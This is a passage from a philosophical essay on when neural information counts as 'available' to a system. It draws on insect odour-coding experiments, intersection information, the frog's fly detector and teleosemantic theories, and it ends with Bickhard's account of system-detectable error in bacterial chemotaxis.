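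MacLeod tested 19 β-lobe neurons in awake, immobilised locusts before and after injecting picrotoxin. The locusts received one-second puffs of odour, including three similar alcohols (pentanol, hexanol and octanol) and blends such as cherry and spearmint. None of the neurons stopped responding to an odour after the injection, but five began to respond to odours that had previously had no effect on them. These new responses appeared in 9 of the 14 combinations of neuron and odour tested in those five. Four of the five still did not respond to some odours, so the drug had not made the neurons respond to everything. By the same criteria, none of ten projection neurons gained a response.

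In many β-lobe neurons, the responses to different odours also became more alike. To measure this, MacLeod divided the two seconds after the start of each puff into 20 equal bins and counted the spikes in each. A program compared these counts with the neuron's average response to each of two odours and picked the odour whose average was closer. Picking at random would be right half the time. A second method measured how many spikes must be added, deleted or moved to turn one series of spikes into another, and chose among all the odours tested on that neuron.

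| Neurons | Method | Correct before picrotoxin | Correct after picrotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-lobe | Spike counts, two odours | about 90% | about 75% |
| Projection | Spike counts, two odours | about 95% | no significant change |
| β-lobe | Changes between series, all odours | 68% | 40% |
| Projection | Changes between series, all odours | 61.8% | 62.1% |

For β-lobe neurons, chance on the second method was about 39 per cent, so almost nothing remained on that measure. Injecting salt water instead of picrotoxin had no such effect in eight β-lobe neurons. Dye injected in the same way stayed inside the antennal lobe, which suggests the picrotoxin did not reach the β-lobe directly.

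When the program's accuracy fell from 90 to 75 per cent, it was still using average responses from before the injection. For one neuron tested with the three alcohols, it was right on all 72 comparisons before the drug and on 113 of 190 (59 per cent) afterwards. With new averages taken after the injection, it was right on 147 of 190 (77 per cent). Some of the information that seemed lost was therefore still present in a changed pattern. An outsider can recover that part by retraining the program, but the locust still has connections suited to the old pattern.

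### Bees that confuse similar odours

A neuron can become less selective without any consequence for the animal. Stopfer and colleagues (1997), in *Impaired odour discrimination on desynchronization of odour-encoding neural assemblies*, had already looked for a consequence in honeybees. Honeybees have a similar rhythm, which picrotoxin also abolishes. The researchers presented an odour together with sugar water, for which a bee extends its proboscis (its tongue), so that the bees learned to extend it to the odour alone. They then tested the bees with the trained odour, a chemically similar odour and a dissimilar one, for example hexanol, octanol and geraniol.

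Control bees responded less to the similar and dissimilar odours than to the trained one. Bees with picrotoxin in their antennal lobes still responded to the trained odour and responded less to the dissimilar one, but they were as likely to respond to the similar odour as to the trained one. The drug had impaired fine discrimination without destroying their sense of smell, their memory of the training or their ability to move the proboscis.

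Together, the two experiments are good evidence that later parts of an insect's brain depend on synchrony. However, they involved different species, and MacLeod notes that nobody knows whether the changes in β-lobe neurons caused the bees' mistakes. Picrotoxin also acts on inhibition, not directly on synchrony. In *Intrinsic and Network Mechanisms Constrain Neural Synchrony in the Moth Antennal Lobe*, Lei, Yu and colleagues (2016) found that it reduced the activity of projection neurons in hawkmoths. The recordings from single locust neurons are evidence against a large effect of that kind, but a β-lobe neuron indirectly pools signals from many projection neurons, so changes too small to detect in one projection neuron could add up.

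*Behavioural correlates of combinatorial versus temporal features of odour codes* reports that locust Kenyon cells were less likely to respond to odours that failed to produce highly coherent activity in the antennal lobe. This gives some support to the idea that a Kenyon cell needs several signals to arrive together. It is in slight tension with the β-lobe results, where removing synchrony added responses and never abolished any. MacLeod leaves open how the β-lobe neurons extract information from the timing.

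It is also possible that the mushroom body needs synchrony to work well but doesn't use the odour information in it. The bees' specific difficulty with similar odours counts against a general breakdown, but does not rule out this possibility. Neither experiment ran the more direct test, which would impose the timing pattern of one odour during a puff of another and check whether the next neurons respond as they do to the first.

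### Intersection information

Often there is no drug that changes one feature of neural activity and spares the rest. Neuroscientists can still ask whether a feature that carries information about the stimulus also predicts the animal's choice. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception by Combining Statistics, Intervention, and Behavior*, use the term *intersection information* for sensory information in neural activity that also informs behaviour. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, give it a mathematical definition. For a stimulus S, a neural feature R and a choice C, it is

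II(S; R; C) = min{SI(S : {R; C}), SI(C : {R; S})}

The shared information SI(S : {R; C}) is the information about the stimulus that R and C both provide, and SI(C : {R; S}) is the information about the choice that R and S both provide. The formula takes the smaller of the two, so the result can't exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables. A feature that predicts only the stimulus scores zero, as does one that predicts only the choice, such as activity reflecting an animal's habit of turning left.

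This comes closer to measuring use than decodability does, but it still measures correlation. Suppose a stimulus is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two neural features, say the timing of some spikes (R₁) and their number (R₂), both copy the stimulus exactly, and the animal's choice copies R₁. R₂ then always matches the choice but has no influence on it.

| Condition | S | R₁ | R₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
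| Normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R₁ reversed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R₁ reversed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R₂ reversed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R₂ reversed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On normal trials each feature perfectly predicts both the stimulus and the choice, and each has 1 bit of intersection information. More normal trials would not show which feature the animal follows, because an animal that followed R₂ would produce the same data. An experimenter can find out only by changing each feature separately. The choice reverses when R₁ is reversed but not when R₂ is.

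Noise in real neurons sometimes makes the two scores differ. If each feature miscopies the stimulus on a random 10 per cent of trials, independently of the other, the choice will follow R₁'s mistakes and not R₂'s. R₁ then has about 0.53 bits of intersection information, while R₂ can have at most 0.32. But if R₂ copies R₁ instead of the stimulus, as the spillover area in the apple example would, it repeats every mistake and the two scores are equal again. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend combining the statistics with interventions.

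Interventions can mislead as well. If an animal chooses 1 whenever at least one of the features is 1, then on trials with stimulus 1, switching off either R₁ or R₂ alone changes nothing, because the other is still on. An experimenter who tried only this would conclude that the animal uses neither. Switching each feature on in turn when the stimulus is 0 would show that it uses both. In practice, as Baker and colleagues point out, experimenters often can't isolate one feature, because stimulating or inactivating nerve tissue tends to affect a whole region.

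### Effects of the wrong kind

Even with perfect interventions, making a causal difference is too weak a condition for availability. When neurons fire, they use energy, slightly warm the tissue around them and increase local blood flow. These changes carry information, which allowed Kamitani and Tong to decode orientation. They also affect the brain, since neurons need the oxygen that blood brings, and temperature affects the speed of the chemical reactions involved in firing. By the causal definition, the information about orientation in someone's blood flow is therefore available to that person's brain. Yet this is a clear example of information that, as far as anyone knows, only an observer reads.

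Requiring that the effect vary with the stimulus doesn't help, because different orientations activate different columns of cells, so they warm slightly different places and have slightly different effects. Requiring an effect on the person's task may not help either, because a small change in temperature could change the answer when someone is close to undecided between two.

The obvious repair is to require that the state have its effect *because* of what it carries information about. This condition is too strict if "because" refers to the immediate physical cause, since no information would then be available to anything. A β-lobe neuron responds to the signals that reach it, and an electrode that produced the same signals with no odour present would cause the same response. The connection with hexanol therefore adds nothing to the immediate cause.

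"Because" could instead refer to how the effect came about. A trained bee extends its proboscis in response to a certain pattern of firing because, during training, that pattern occurred when hexanol was present and sugar came with the hexanol. If the pattern had occurred at random, the bee would not have learned to respond to it. On this reading the correlation does help explain the response, and Dretske builds on explanations of this kind in his account of states that cause behaviour because of what they indicate. This reading plausibly excludes the warmth, but only by adding a history of learning or selection to the causal definition. A third reading, that the bee responds because it takes the pattern as a sign of hexanol, is circular.

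### Information that is never used

If availability requires that a state *actually* make a difference, the condition is also too strict. Two bees might both learn that hexanol comes with sugar. One meets hexanol again and extends its proboscis, while the other dies before meeting it again. The second bee's memory made no difference to its behaviour, but it would be strange to conclude that the information was available only to the first, because the difference between them was a matter of luck.

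Baker and colleagues discuss a similar case in working memory, which holds information for a short time. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex may keep firing to hold an item that turns out not to matter and has no observable effect on behaviour. They suggest that we can still count the item as used by the working-memory system itself. This preserves the example as a case of use, but makes the standard for use very weak. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) deny that a digital camera represents what it photographs, partly because the picture it stores does not affect its future states. If a store used an item merely by holding it, the camera would count as using its stored picture.

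A better repair is to replace "is used" with "would be used if". The second bee would have extended its proboscis if it had met hexanol, so the information was available all along. The same applies to the walker who stays at home. We must also require that a change in the stored state would have changed the answer. This excludes cases where someone sitting in a green room would say "green" if asked the colour of the walls, but might find the answer by looking instead of using the stored state.

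It is harder to decide which conditions to allow after the "if". The camera's pictures would affect its behaviour if someone installed a program that compared new pictures with old ones. A brain area with no outgoing connections would influence other areas if it grew some. We might exclude these cases by allowing changes in what the system receives but not in how it works. The bee would still qualify, because it needs only a puff of hexanol.

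This limit works in many cases, including some that seem difficult. The person who memorised a foreign phrase by sound can recite it on request, so its sound is available. Its meaning becomes available only after lessons change how the person processes the language, which seems right. The encrypted file is harder to handle, because a computer may have the decryption software and lack only the key. Typing in the key changes the computer's input but not how it works, so the limit would count the contents as available to a computer that can't read them. We could forbid inputs that supply something the system needs to extract the information, but that would also rule out some questions and reminders that help a person remember.

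The conditional also fails to exclude effects of the wrong kind. A tree's rings have no effect on how its trunk moves on a windless day, but they would if the wind blew. A definition that required actual effects would include the rings only in windy weather, while the conditional version includes them on calm days too.

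## The frog's fly detector: consumers and their functions

Information in a state might be available to a system if the system contains a consumer, a part that takes the state as input, whose *function* is to act on that state. A consumer's function is what it is supposed to do. On the usual account, this is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that caused selection or learning to preserve them. The trained bee meets this definition, since it has connections that exist because they linked a pattern of firing to a reward during training.

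The definition handles two kinds of case that a purely causal definition gets wrong. Firing neurons warm their neighbours, but as far as anyone knows, no part of the brain exists because its predecessors responded usefully to that warmth. The bee that dies before it meets hexanol again has parts whose function is to act on its memory, because a part can have a function it never performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any.

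Philosophers have tried out this idea mostly on one animal, the frog.

### What the cells respond to

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve of leopard frogs. They stretched each frog out on a cork platform, a position in which frogs keep still, and placed an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across in front of its eye. They could move small objects around inside the hemisphere with a magnet held outside it. Earlier researchers had mostly used spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues also wanted to show the frogs things they would eat or flee from.

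"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" reports four main kinds of fibre in the frog's optic nerve. One kind responds to sharp edges, one to small convex objects, one to moving edges and one to dimming. Each kind ends in its own layer of the tectum, the main visual area of the frog's brain, and each layer forms a map of what the eye sees.

The second kind, the convexity detectors, became famous. Each fibre fires when a small dark object enters the part of the visual field it covers, and keeps firing if the object stops there. A dark square slightly wider than that area produced no response when it entered edge first, but a good one when it entered corner first. The fibre did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object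 to the photograph and moved both together. Making the light 300 times dimmer had little effect.

The frog's behaviour is similarly selective. According to Lettvin and colleagues, a frog will starve among food that doesn't move, but will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a dangled bit of meat.

The frogs were lying still during the recordings, so the recordings don't show that the convexity detectors make a frog snap. The cells deeper in the tectum responded quite differently from the fibres and covered much larger parts of the visual field, so there must be further processing between the fibres and the tongue. The "fly detector" of the philosophical literature simplifies all this to a single state, R, which is caused by small dark moving things and in turn causes the frog to snap.

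Lettvin and colleagues describe the convexity detectors in two ways. Their official rule is to name a fibre after the quality that excites it most, in this case roughly being small, dark, convex and moving. But they also admit they are tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", which describes what the fibres do for the frog. These two descriptions correspond to the main positions in the later debate.

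### Four accounts of one snap

Suppose someone flicks a lead pellet past a frog. R occurs, and the frog snaps at the pellet and swallows it. R was inaccurate if it means *food* or *fly*, but accurate if it means *small dark moving thing*, in which case the frog just had bad luck.

Dretske's later theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), begins with indication. R indicates F if, in the animal's normal conditions, R occurs only when F is present. A state that indicates something becomes a representation as follows:

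1. R indicates F but does not yet control any particular movement.
2. The animal sometimes makes a movement M when F is present, and this brings a reward.
3. Learning strengthens the connection from R to M *because* R indicates F, as it did when the bees learned to respond to hexanol.
4. R now has the function of indicating F. If R later occurs without F, it misrepresents.

The frog doesn't fit this sequence well, because it inherits most of the connection between seeing and snapping. Selection recruited R in the frog's ancestors. Dretske allows that selection can also give a state the function of indicating something, but he denies that R's meaning then explains why *this* frog snaps. This frog has the connection because of its genes, and would have it even if R had indicated nothing during the frog's life.

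Dretske's notion of indication is strict, so if seeds and pellets sometimes drift past, R indicates only small dark moving things, not flies. In a pond where every small dark moving thing is a fly, R indicates both, and the four steps give no reason to choose one over the other as its content. Dretske saw this difficulty and thought that only an animal that can learn new signs of the same thing could have representations with definite contents.

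Ruth Millikan starts from the consumer instead. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates her approach with a monkey's alarm call. One monkey produces the call and the others, its consumers, respond. The call's content is the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that aims the tongue and swallows what it catches. That machinery exists because it fed earlier frogs, which it did when something nutritious was where the tongue landed. R therefore means something like *food there now*, and the pellet makes R false even though nothing in the frog's eye is broken.

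In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander looks at the detector's function rather than the consumer's. The detector has the function of producing R in response to a certain kind of thing, and R represents that kind of thing. Selection favoured the detector because it helped frogs to eat, but its cells responded to nutritious things only by responding to their size, darkness and movement. R therefore means *small dark moving thing*, and producing R in response to the pellet is not an error. Neander's example of an error is a sick frog whose damaged visual system produces R when a snail crawls by. R is false in this case even if the snail would make a good meal.

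In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea (2018) combines elements of these views. He begins with *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system achieves robustly, in varied circumstances, and that have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by their contribution to keeping the organism alive. One of the frog's task functions is to catch food. Shea then asks which of R's correlations directly explains how the frog achieves this. The correlation with small dark moving things explains it only because such things are usually food. The correlation with food explains it directly, so R means roughly *food there*. Unlike Millikan, Shea requires R to carry information about what it represents. He also requires R to play a part in an internal process by which the system performs the task.

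| Account | What fixes the content | What R means | Lead pellet | Edible snail, damaged eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What R indicated when it was recruited | Small dark moving thing, or undetermined if all such things were flies | Correct on the first reading | Wrong on the first reading |
| Millikan | What the consumer needs in order to succeed | Food | Wrong | Correct |
| Neander | What the detector has the function of responding to | Small dark moving thing | Correct | Wrong |
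| Shea | The correlation that directly explains success at the task | Food | Wrong | Correct |

None of the four clearly makes the content *fly*. A small moth feeds the frog as well as a fly does, and it excites the same cells.

Jerry Fodor considered the disagreement a sign that the whole approach fails. He argued that frogs that snapped at flies and frogs that snapped at small dark moving things ate the same things, so natural selection cannot have favored one description over the other. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this kind of indeterminacy the main objection to such theories, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to answer it.

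Selection distinguishes between properties that always occur together if only one of them affects the outcome. Sober's example is a toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. If only the smallest balls are green, the green balls end up at the bottom because of their size, not their colour. In the frog's case, however, both properties have effects. The fly's darkness and movement affect the frog's eye, and its nutritional value matters in the stomach. Millikan and Neander emphasise different links in the same causal chain, and it is hard to see what further fact about frogs would show that one of them is right.

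This is a smaller problem for a definition of availability than for a theory of meaning. All four accounts allow that something in the frog has the function of acting on R, but they differ on which information is available as a result. Millikan's account has an odd consequence for a frog that grows up in a laboratory where small dark moving things are never food. R carries no information about food there, yet on her account it still means *food*. The frog has a representation but no corresponding information for anything to use. A definition of availability must therefore require the correlation as well as the function, as Shea's account does.

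### Senders and receivers

A simple mathematical model shows how a state can come to have a consumer without anyone intending it. David Lewis devised it in 1969 to explain conventions among people, and Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), extended it to animals and cells that understand nothing. In the frog's case, the world is in one of two states, *insect* or *no insect*, with equal probability. A sender, here the retina, either fires or stays silent. A receiver, here the part that controls the tongue, either snaps or waits. The receiver has access to the world only through the sender. The pair scores 1 if the receiver snaps at an insect or waits when there is none, and 0 otherwise.

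If σ is the rule that gives the sender's signal for each state of the world s, and ρ is the rule that gives the receiver's act for each signal, the average payoff is

Σ p(s) · payoff(s, ρ(σ(s)))

There are four possible rules for each side, and so sixteen pairs. Two pairs score 1, two score 0 and the other twelve score 1/2. Some examples:

| The sender fires | The receiver snaps | Information in the signal | Average payoff |
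|---|---|---|---|
| When there is an insect | When the sender fires | 1 bit | 1 |
| When there is no insect | When the sender is silent | 1 bit | 1 |
| When there is an insect | When the sender is silent | 1 bit | 0 |
| When there is an insect | Always | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| Always | When the sender fires | 0 bits | 1/2 |

Now suppose that pairs with higher scores leave more offspring. From nearly any starting mixture, the population ends up with one of the first two arrangements, although some populations get stuck with receivers that ignore the signal if one state is much more common than the other. Chance determines which of the two arrangements a population reaches, so firing could have meant either thing. Skyrms measures what a signal means by how it changes the probabilities of the states, so Sebastián and Artiga classify his theory as informational.

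The table also separates information, causal influence and success, which are easy to confuse. In the first four rows, the signal carries the full bit about insects, but in the fourth the receiver ignores it. In the third row, the signal makes a causal difference every time, yet the receiver gets everything wrong, like a person who has just put on the flipping prism glasses. The first and third rows match in information and causal influence but differ in success, which is also what allows selection to preserve the receiver's rule.

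A signal can be useful to its consumer even if it is unreliable. Suppose that an insect provides 10 units of energy, a snap uses 1, and only one in five of the things that cause R is an insect. A frog that snaps whenever R occurs gains an average of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 unit per snap, while a frog that never snaps gains nothing. Selection will preserve the response even though it fails four times out of five, and would do so for any success rate above one in ten. Millikan makes this point with beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn of danger. Most slaps may be false alarms, but they still mean *danger*, because the beavers' response of diving is useful only when there is danger.

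Peter Godfrey-Smith has applied the model to senders and receivers inside a single organism, where both usually benefit from the same outcomes. He and other philosophers have also questioned how well it fits brains. In a brain, the same network often both produces and uses a state, so there may be no separate receiver.

### Can we describe the consumer without calling it a reader?

Lettvin and colleagues write that the eye "speaks to the brain", and compare a nerve fibre to a man who watches the clouds and reports on them in code to a weather station. Someone at the station has to understand the code. If the frog's tectum also needed someone inside it to understand the fibre's signals, that reader would need another reader inside it, and so on.

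Defenders of *teleosemantics*, the family of theories that explain content by means of functions, say that they can describe the consumer without any such vocabulary. Applied to availability, their definition would be something like this:

> The information that R carries about X is available to system S if S contains a part T that exists partly because earlier parts of its kind produced a movement M after R occurred, and M benefited earlier systems when X was the case.

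"Benefited" means that the earlier systems left more offspring. For a connection an animal has learned, the earlier systems are the same animal at earlier times, and the benefit is whatever strengthened the connection. The definition's other terms concern causes, correlations and history. A biologist could confirm that a kind of cell meets the definition without deciding whether it reads anything, just as biologists can find out that hearts are for pumping blood without attributing intentions to hearts. PhilPapers describes biological function as a scientifically respectable, non-semantic property.

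Keeping the definition free of mental terms takes some care. Dretske first defined information in terms of what the receiver already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that knowledge is a representational state, so he had to replace it with "channel conditions", facts about the circumstances in which the signal travels. Functions need similar care because some depend on intentions, which are also representations. A computer trackpad's function, for example, depends on what its designer or user intended. The definition therefore has to rely on functions that selection or learning produced, not on those that a designer assigned.

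Some people object that a function is something a part is *supposed* to do, which seems to require a rule that somebody made. The usual reply is that "supposed to" is shorthand for facts about what a part's predecessors did, together with the fact that the part may fail to do the same. For example, a frog's blocked optic nerve fails to do what earlier optic nerves did, and this is true without anyone having made a rule.

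A more serious worry is that Shea chooses between *food* and *small dark moving thing* by asking which correlation most directly explains the frog's success. If the answer depended on what an investigator wanted to know, an outside observer would again help determine what the state represents. The philosopher Frances Egan has argued that Shea's account contains an unrecognised pragmatic element, and Shea (2019) responds to this charge in replies also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*. The definition above is less vulnerable to the charge, because nobody's interests affect whether T exists as a result of what earlier parts did. But the definition doesn't settle what X is. Both the food and its darkness were present when the snap succeeded, so it counts information about both as available.

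The definition provides an answer, at least in outline, to the argument that "available" must be either trivial or circular, because it requires more than having some effect and does not presuppose a reader. It also excludes the tree's rings. Wood exists because earlier wood held trees up and carried water, not because the number of rings matched the tree's behaviour to its age.

### Kidneys, leaves and enzymes

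Silk trees fold their leaves together at night. Chemicals whose levels follow the tree's internal daily clock open or close channels in the cells of a joint at the base of each leaf. Water then flows into or out of these cells, and the leaf moves as they swell or shrink. Silk trees have this joint partly because it folded their ancestors' leaves at the right times. By the definition, the information that it is night is available to the tree.

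Many other mechanisms qualify. When a person's blood becomes too concentrated, a region of the brain releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. Phosphofructokinase, an enzyme that cells use to break down sugar, works more slowly when the cell has plenty of ATP, the molecule that supplies its energy, because ATP binds to a second site on the enzyme. It would be odd to say that the enzyme represents how much energy the cell has. A thermostat fails to qualify only because its function comes from its designers, whereas the kidney, which does much the same kind of job, is a product of natural selection.

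William Ramsey thinks this excess reveals a mistake. In "Demands on a representational theory", the first chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he asks the reader to imagine explaining some mental ability without representations. The explanation would presumably mention internal states that respond to particular inputs and help produce behaviour. But by a popular standard, such states already represent those inputs, so a theory of the mind without representations has become almost inconceivable. Ramsey concludes that "representation" now often means little more than "inner" or "causally relevant" state. He compares the notion of representation to the solid spheres that held the stars in Ptolemy's astronomy, which Copernicus kept although his system no longer needed them.

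Ramsey's remedy is the *job description challenge*. Anyone who calls a state a representation has to show that it does the job of representing in the system, and that standing for something is part of how it does that job. A map meets the challenge because a traveller can work out a new route from how its lines match the roads. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves and makes the gun fire, but we gain nothing by adding that the pin represents the trigger pull, so it fails the challenge. Ramsey puts detectors like the frog's in the same class as the firing pin.

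Shea's general reply is that the chain of neural causes from the eye to the tongue explains why the tongue moved, but not why moving it fed the frog. To explain that, we need to mention the relation between R and things outside the frog. This is a good reply to the claim that R's relation to food explains nothing, but it doesn't distinguish the frog from the kidney. The chain from the hormone to the kidney also doesn't explain why returning water to the blood is useful at that moment. To explain that, we need to mention that the hormone correlates with how concentrated the blood is.

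Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), also holds that theories built on correlation and function are far too liberal, and he reserves representation for something more like perception. Perceptual systems have *constancies*, meaning that they respond to the same property in the world even when it affects the senses in different ways. The frog's convexity detectors respond to visual angle. An object that spans one degree might be 3 mm long at a distance of 18 cm or 3 cm long at 1.8 metres, and the cells cannot distinguish the two. But David Ingle and Jörg-Peter Ewert later found that frogs and toads take distance into account when they respond to prey of different sizes, so the animal might pass Burge's test even though the fibres in its optic nerve would fail. Burge takes representation to be a basic kind that psychology should not try to reduce. Others, including Kim Sterelny and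 Peter Schulte, have adopted constancy as an extra condition within a reductive theory.

Adding this condition excludes the hormone, at least if only one kind of stimulus triggers its release. But it may exclude too much. When honeybees smell a familiar flower in the hive, they fly to the place where they have found that flower before. The smell may reach them in only one way, through a particular mixture of chemicals at the antennae, so no constancy is involved. But the bees combine the smell with a memory of the location, and reward can change what they do next. The condition would wrongly exclude this case because it depends on how the bees detect the flower rather than on how they use the smell.

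### What a consumer has to be able to do

Rosa Cao and Patrick Butlin place the extra conditions on the consumer instead. Cao requires *competence* and *flexibility*. A competent consumer can use the signals it receives to obtain rewards from its environment. A flexible one has some freedom in how it responds to a given signal.

A single neuron does poorly by these standards. Its environment consists of other cells, and its inputs are the chemicals they release. A cell in the frog's tectum has no contact with flies and isn't fed for detecting one correctly. According to *Evolving Enactivism*, Cao allows that such cells may receive minimal semantic information, but "vanishingly little" of it. In her view, the best example of a system that uses semantic information is the whole organism. The system here is therefore the frog, and information about flies is available to it but hardly at all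 to any of its cells. On this view, neuroscientists who describe one brain area as representing the world for the next are mostly speaking loosely. In *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) lists patterns of neural activity and states that carry information for a user as two different notions of representation, and notes that not all useful biological processes involve representations.

Flexibility is hard to define precisely. As Butlin reads Cao, even the kidney may have some, because a different hormone could have played the same role if evolution had gone differently. Butlin wants a condition that excludes the kidney, and he rejects two simple candidates. The first is that the consumer can respond in more than one way to the same state. The joint at the base of a silk tree's leaf could meet this condition if the tree sometimes blocked its own leaf-closing chemical, but the joint would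 be no more active than before. The second is that the consumer can produce the same behaviour in response to something else. The kidney would meet this condition if a second hormone had the same effect as vasopressin.

Butlin's own proposal compares two mechanisms: the smallest one whose function includes behaving differently when the state occurs, and the smallest one whose function is to generate the resulting behaviour. If neither is a component of the other, the state has an active consumer. In the silk tree, the channels that respond to the chemical are components of the joint that moves the leaf, so the two mechanisms are not separate. When an ant smells an alarm signal and rushes towards its source, the mechanism that detects the smell is separate from the one that moves the legs, which the ant also uses on many other occasions. The separation matters to Butlin because it gives representation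 a role in explanation. The leg mechanism explains how the ant runs. The smell mechanism explains how the ant comes to run at the right time, and talk of representation belongs to this second explanation.

This also partly answers Ramsey, because it identifies the distinctive job as coordinating behaviour with circumstances. The frog probably passes. Lettvin and colleagues report that frogs escape enemies by leaping towards darker places, so the machinery for leaping can work without the fly detector. The snap of the tongue is less clear, since catching prey is most of what the tongue does.

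Applying the condition inside a brain is harder, as Butlin acknowledges. Activity in the human orbitofrontal cortex seems to represent how rewarding different outcomes would be, and other areas use it to work out which action is best. If we count the person's action as the resulting behaviour, the mechanism that selects the action is separate from the one that moves the muscles, and the condition is easy to meet. If we count only the next step of the calculation as the behaviour, the same network may both respond to the state and generate that step. Whether the state has an active consumer then depends on where we say the behaviour begins. Butlin presents his condition as sufficient but not necessary, so a state that fails it may still represent something for another reason.

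Cao's survey includes a more demanding kind of state described by Sterelny, which tracks some aspect of the world but does not have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. The walker's memory of the way home qualifies because it can help with walking, giving directions or drawing a map. The frog's R does not qualify if all it does is trigger a snap. Reserving "representation" for these decoupled states would rule out kidneys and enzymes, but it would also exclude the frog, the example on which philosophers developed the theory.

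A defender of the liberal view can also accept the result and say that representation comes in very simple forms, so the kidney is an uninteresting case of it rather than a counterexample. This is consistent, but it weakens the claim that the definition captures what we wanted from "available to the system itself". We wanted to know what the walker has that the tree lacks, and on this view the tree's leaves give it the same thing.

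### Functions that lie in the past

On this definition, whether information is available to a frog depends on what happened to its ancestors. Bickhard rejects theories that define content by history because the frog has no access to that history.

The best-known form of this objection is Donald Davidson's story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the molecules form an exact physical copy of a living person. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the common intuition that Swampman has thoughts from the start, and lists Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander among the philosophers whose theories conflict with it. A frog formed this way would raise the same problem. It would catch flies and live on them, and cutting its optic nerve would stop it from catching them. But it would have no ancestors, so its tongue would have no function, and by the definition the information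 in its eyes would not be available to it.

Teleosemanticists usually reply that a fact about the past can make something true now even if no one consults it. A banknote is genuine because of where it was printed, and a shopkeeper can spend it without knowing this. They also compare their theories to the discovery that water is H₂O. People could recognise water long before they knew what it was, so ordinary intuitions about strange cases are weak evidence about its nature. The comparison is fair for meaning, because it was never obvious what the deeper facts about meaning would be. It is less convincing for availability, because "available" seems to describe what a system can do now, and the two frogs can do exactly the same things.

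One might avoid the appeal to history by adopting Robert Cummins's theory, on which a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system. The swamp frog's eye contributes to catching flies, so on this theory it has a function as soon as it exists. But the theory makes it hard to say that a part malfunctions, since a part that can no longer contribute also seems to have lost its function. Someone also has to choose which activity to analyse. Warm neurons contribute to the temperature of the head, so a physiologist studying head temperature would give them a function too.

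Shea accepts that a swamp creature has no task functions at first, but on his account it can soon acquire some. Once catching flies has helped keep the swamp frog alive, this outcome has begun to stabilise the mechanism that produces it. The frog's abilities then differ from those the theory attributes to it only during its first few meals.

The gap also occurs in ordinary evolution. Suppose that cells in the eyes of some early frogs already carried information about small moving things, but the frogs' brains did nothing with it. Then a mutation gave one frog a connection from those cells to its tongue. The connection helped that frog catch more flies than its neighbours because the cells responded to small moving things. If functions come only from past selection, the information was not available to this frog, but it was available to descendants with the same connection. Selection preserved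 the connection because the first frog could already use the information, so it seems wrong to say that its descendants were the first to have it available.

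## A bacterium following sugar: errors a system can detect for itself

When the first frog with the new connection snapped at something, it either swallowed a fly or it didn't, and it ended up in a different internal state in each case. The philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard thinks that differences like this one make a representation available to the animal that has it. His definition is roughly this:

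> A state's content is available to a system only if the system can at least sometimes detect that the state is wrong.

Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, calls this *system-detectable error*. The system may detect its errors rarely and unreliably, but it has to be able to detect them. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard argues that a state can be right for a system only if it could also be wrong for that system, and that a state that can be neither represents nothing to it. He also has the more practical reason that animals learn from their mistakes, which they couldn't do if their mistakes made no difference to them.

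### Swimming and tumbling

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by comparing the concentration of a chemical over the past second with the concentration a few seconds earlier, according to Harvard MCB's *More Tricks in Bacterial Chemotaxis*. If a chemical such as sugar is becoming more concentrated, the cell tends to keep swimming in the same direction. Otherwise it tumbles and sets off in a new direction, more or less at random. The receptor system controls this by attaching a phosphate group to a small protein called CheY, which then binds to the motors that drive the cell and makes a change of direction more likely. When the sugar concentration is rising, less CheY carries a phosphate group, so the cell turns less often.

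Bickhard takes the example of the bacterium from the psychologist Donald Campbell and first uses it to explain what a function is. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, melts its own wax and draws in oxygen. He counts these effects as serving a function because they help the flame continue, whether or not they were selected for. On this view, a swamp frog's heart serves a function as soon as it beats. But a flame can't do anything else if its wax runs out, whereas the bacterium can switch between swimming and tumbling as conditions change.

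He also uses the example to discuss representation. Swimming on helps the bacterium only if there is food ahead. *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation* argues that any action an organism triggers presupposes that conditions are suitable for it, and that this presupposition may be false. If a substance fits the sugar receptors but provides no energy, the bacterium will swim towards it, and the presupposition will be false.

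However, the bacterium is a doubtful example of *detecting* an error. The concentration of the useless substance keeps rising, so the cell's comparison gives no sign that anything is wrong. The cell does tumble when the concentration of real sugar falls, but this may simply be a new response to a new condition. We could call the fall a failure if we treated the earlier concentration as a standard that the later one has to meet. Bickhard himself seems to see the bacterium as a borderline case. In *Interactivism*, he says that representation originates in indications of what an animal could do next, and describes the bacterium as a simpler system in which detecting a condition just triggers an action.

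### Codes and borrowed content

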